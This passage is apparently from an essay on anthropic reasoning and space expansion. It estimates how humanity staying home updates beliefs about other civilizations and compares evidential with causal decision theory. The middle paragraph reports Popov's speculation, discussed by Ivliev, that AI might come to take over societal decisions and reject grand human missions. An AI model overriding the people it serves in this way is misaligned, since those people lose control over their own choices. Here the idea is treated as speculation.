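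The effect can be larger for someone who rejects SIA and has a fixed estimate of how many civilizations reach our stage. If that person thinks k is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, its average is 25.5%. Learning that humanity had not expanded would lower the average to about 17%, so the expected number of expanding civilizations would fall by a third. In the simple model, a drop from one other civilization within range to 0.67 lowers d from 42% to 30%, while a drop from ten to 6.7 leaves it above 99%. Many people who reject SIA already have a low d, so this update can't lower it as much.

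The reason for staying home also matters. If humanity gave up advanced AI because it could not make AI safe, we would learn little from that about civilizations that could. Popov suggested in 2026, in an argument Ivliev discusses, that AI might keep civilizations at home. As societies became too complex for people to plan for, AI would take a larger part in their decisions and discourage expansion driven mainly by prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that such motives are common among humans but doubts that every civilization would stay home, because an AI could reject grand human missions and still find good reasons to send probes. If Popov were right, civilizations that kept their AI under control might leave most of space empty, and a civilization that had given up AI could not count on them to settle space in its place.

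Evidential decision theory can lead to a strange conclusion. Suppose that an attempt to expand would certainly kill everyone on Earth without producing an expanding AI, and that other civilizations run much less risk. Suppose we would expect them to settle 64% of our space if we made the attempt but only 60% if we did not, because our attempt would be evidence that they were attempting it too. An evidential decision theorist who counted only how space was used would then prefer the doomed attempt. A causal decision theorist would reply that our choice does not affect what the others do, so the attempt would kill everyone on Earth and gain nothing.
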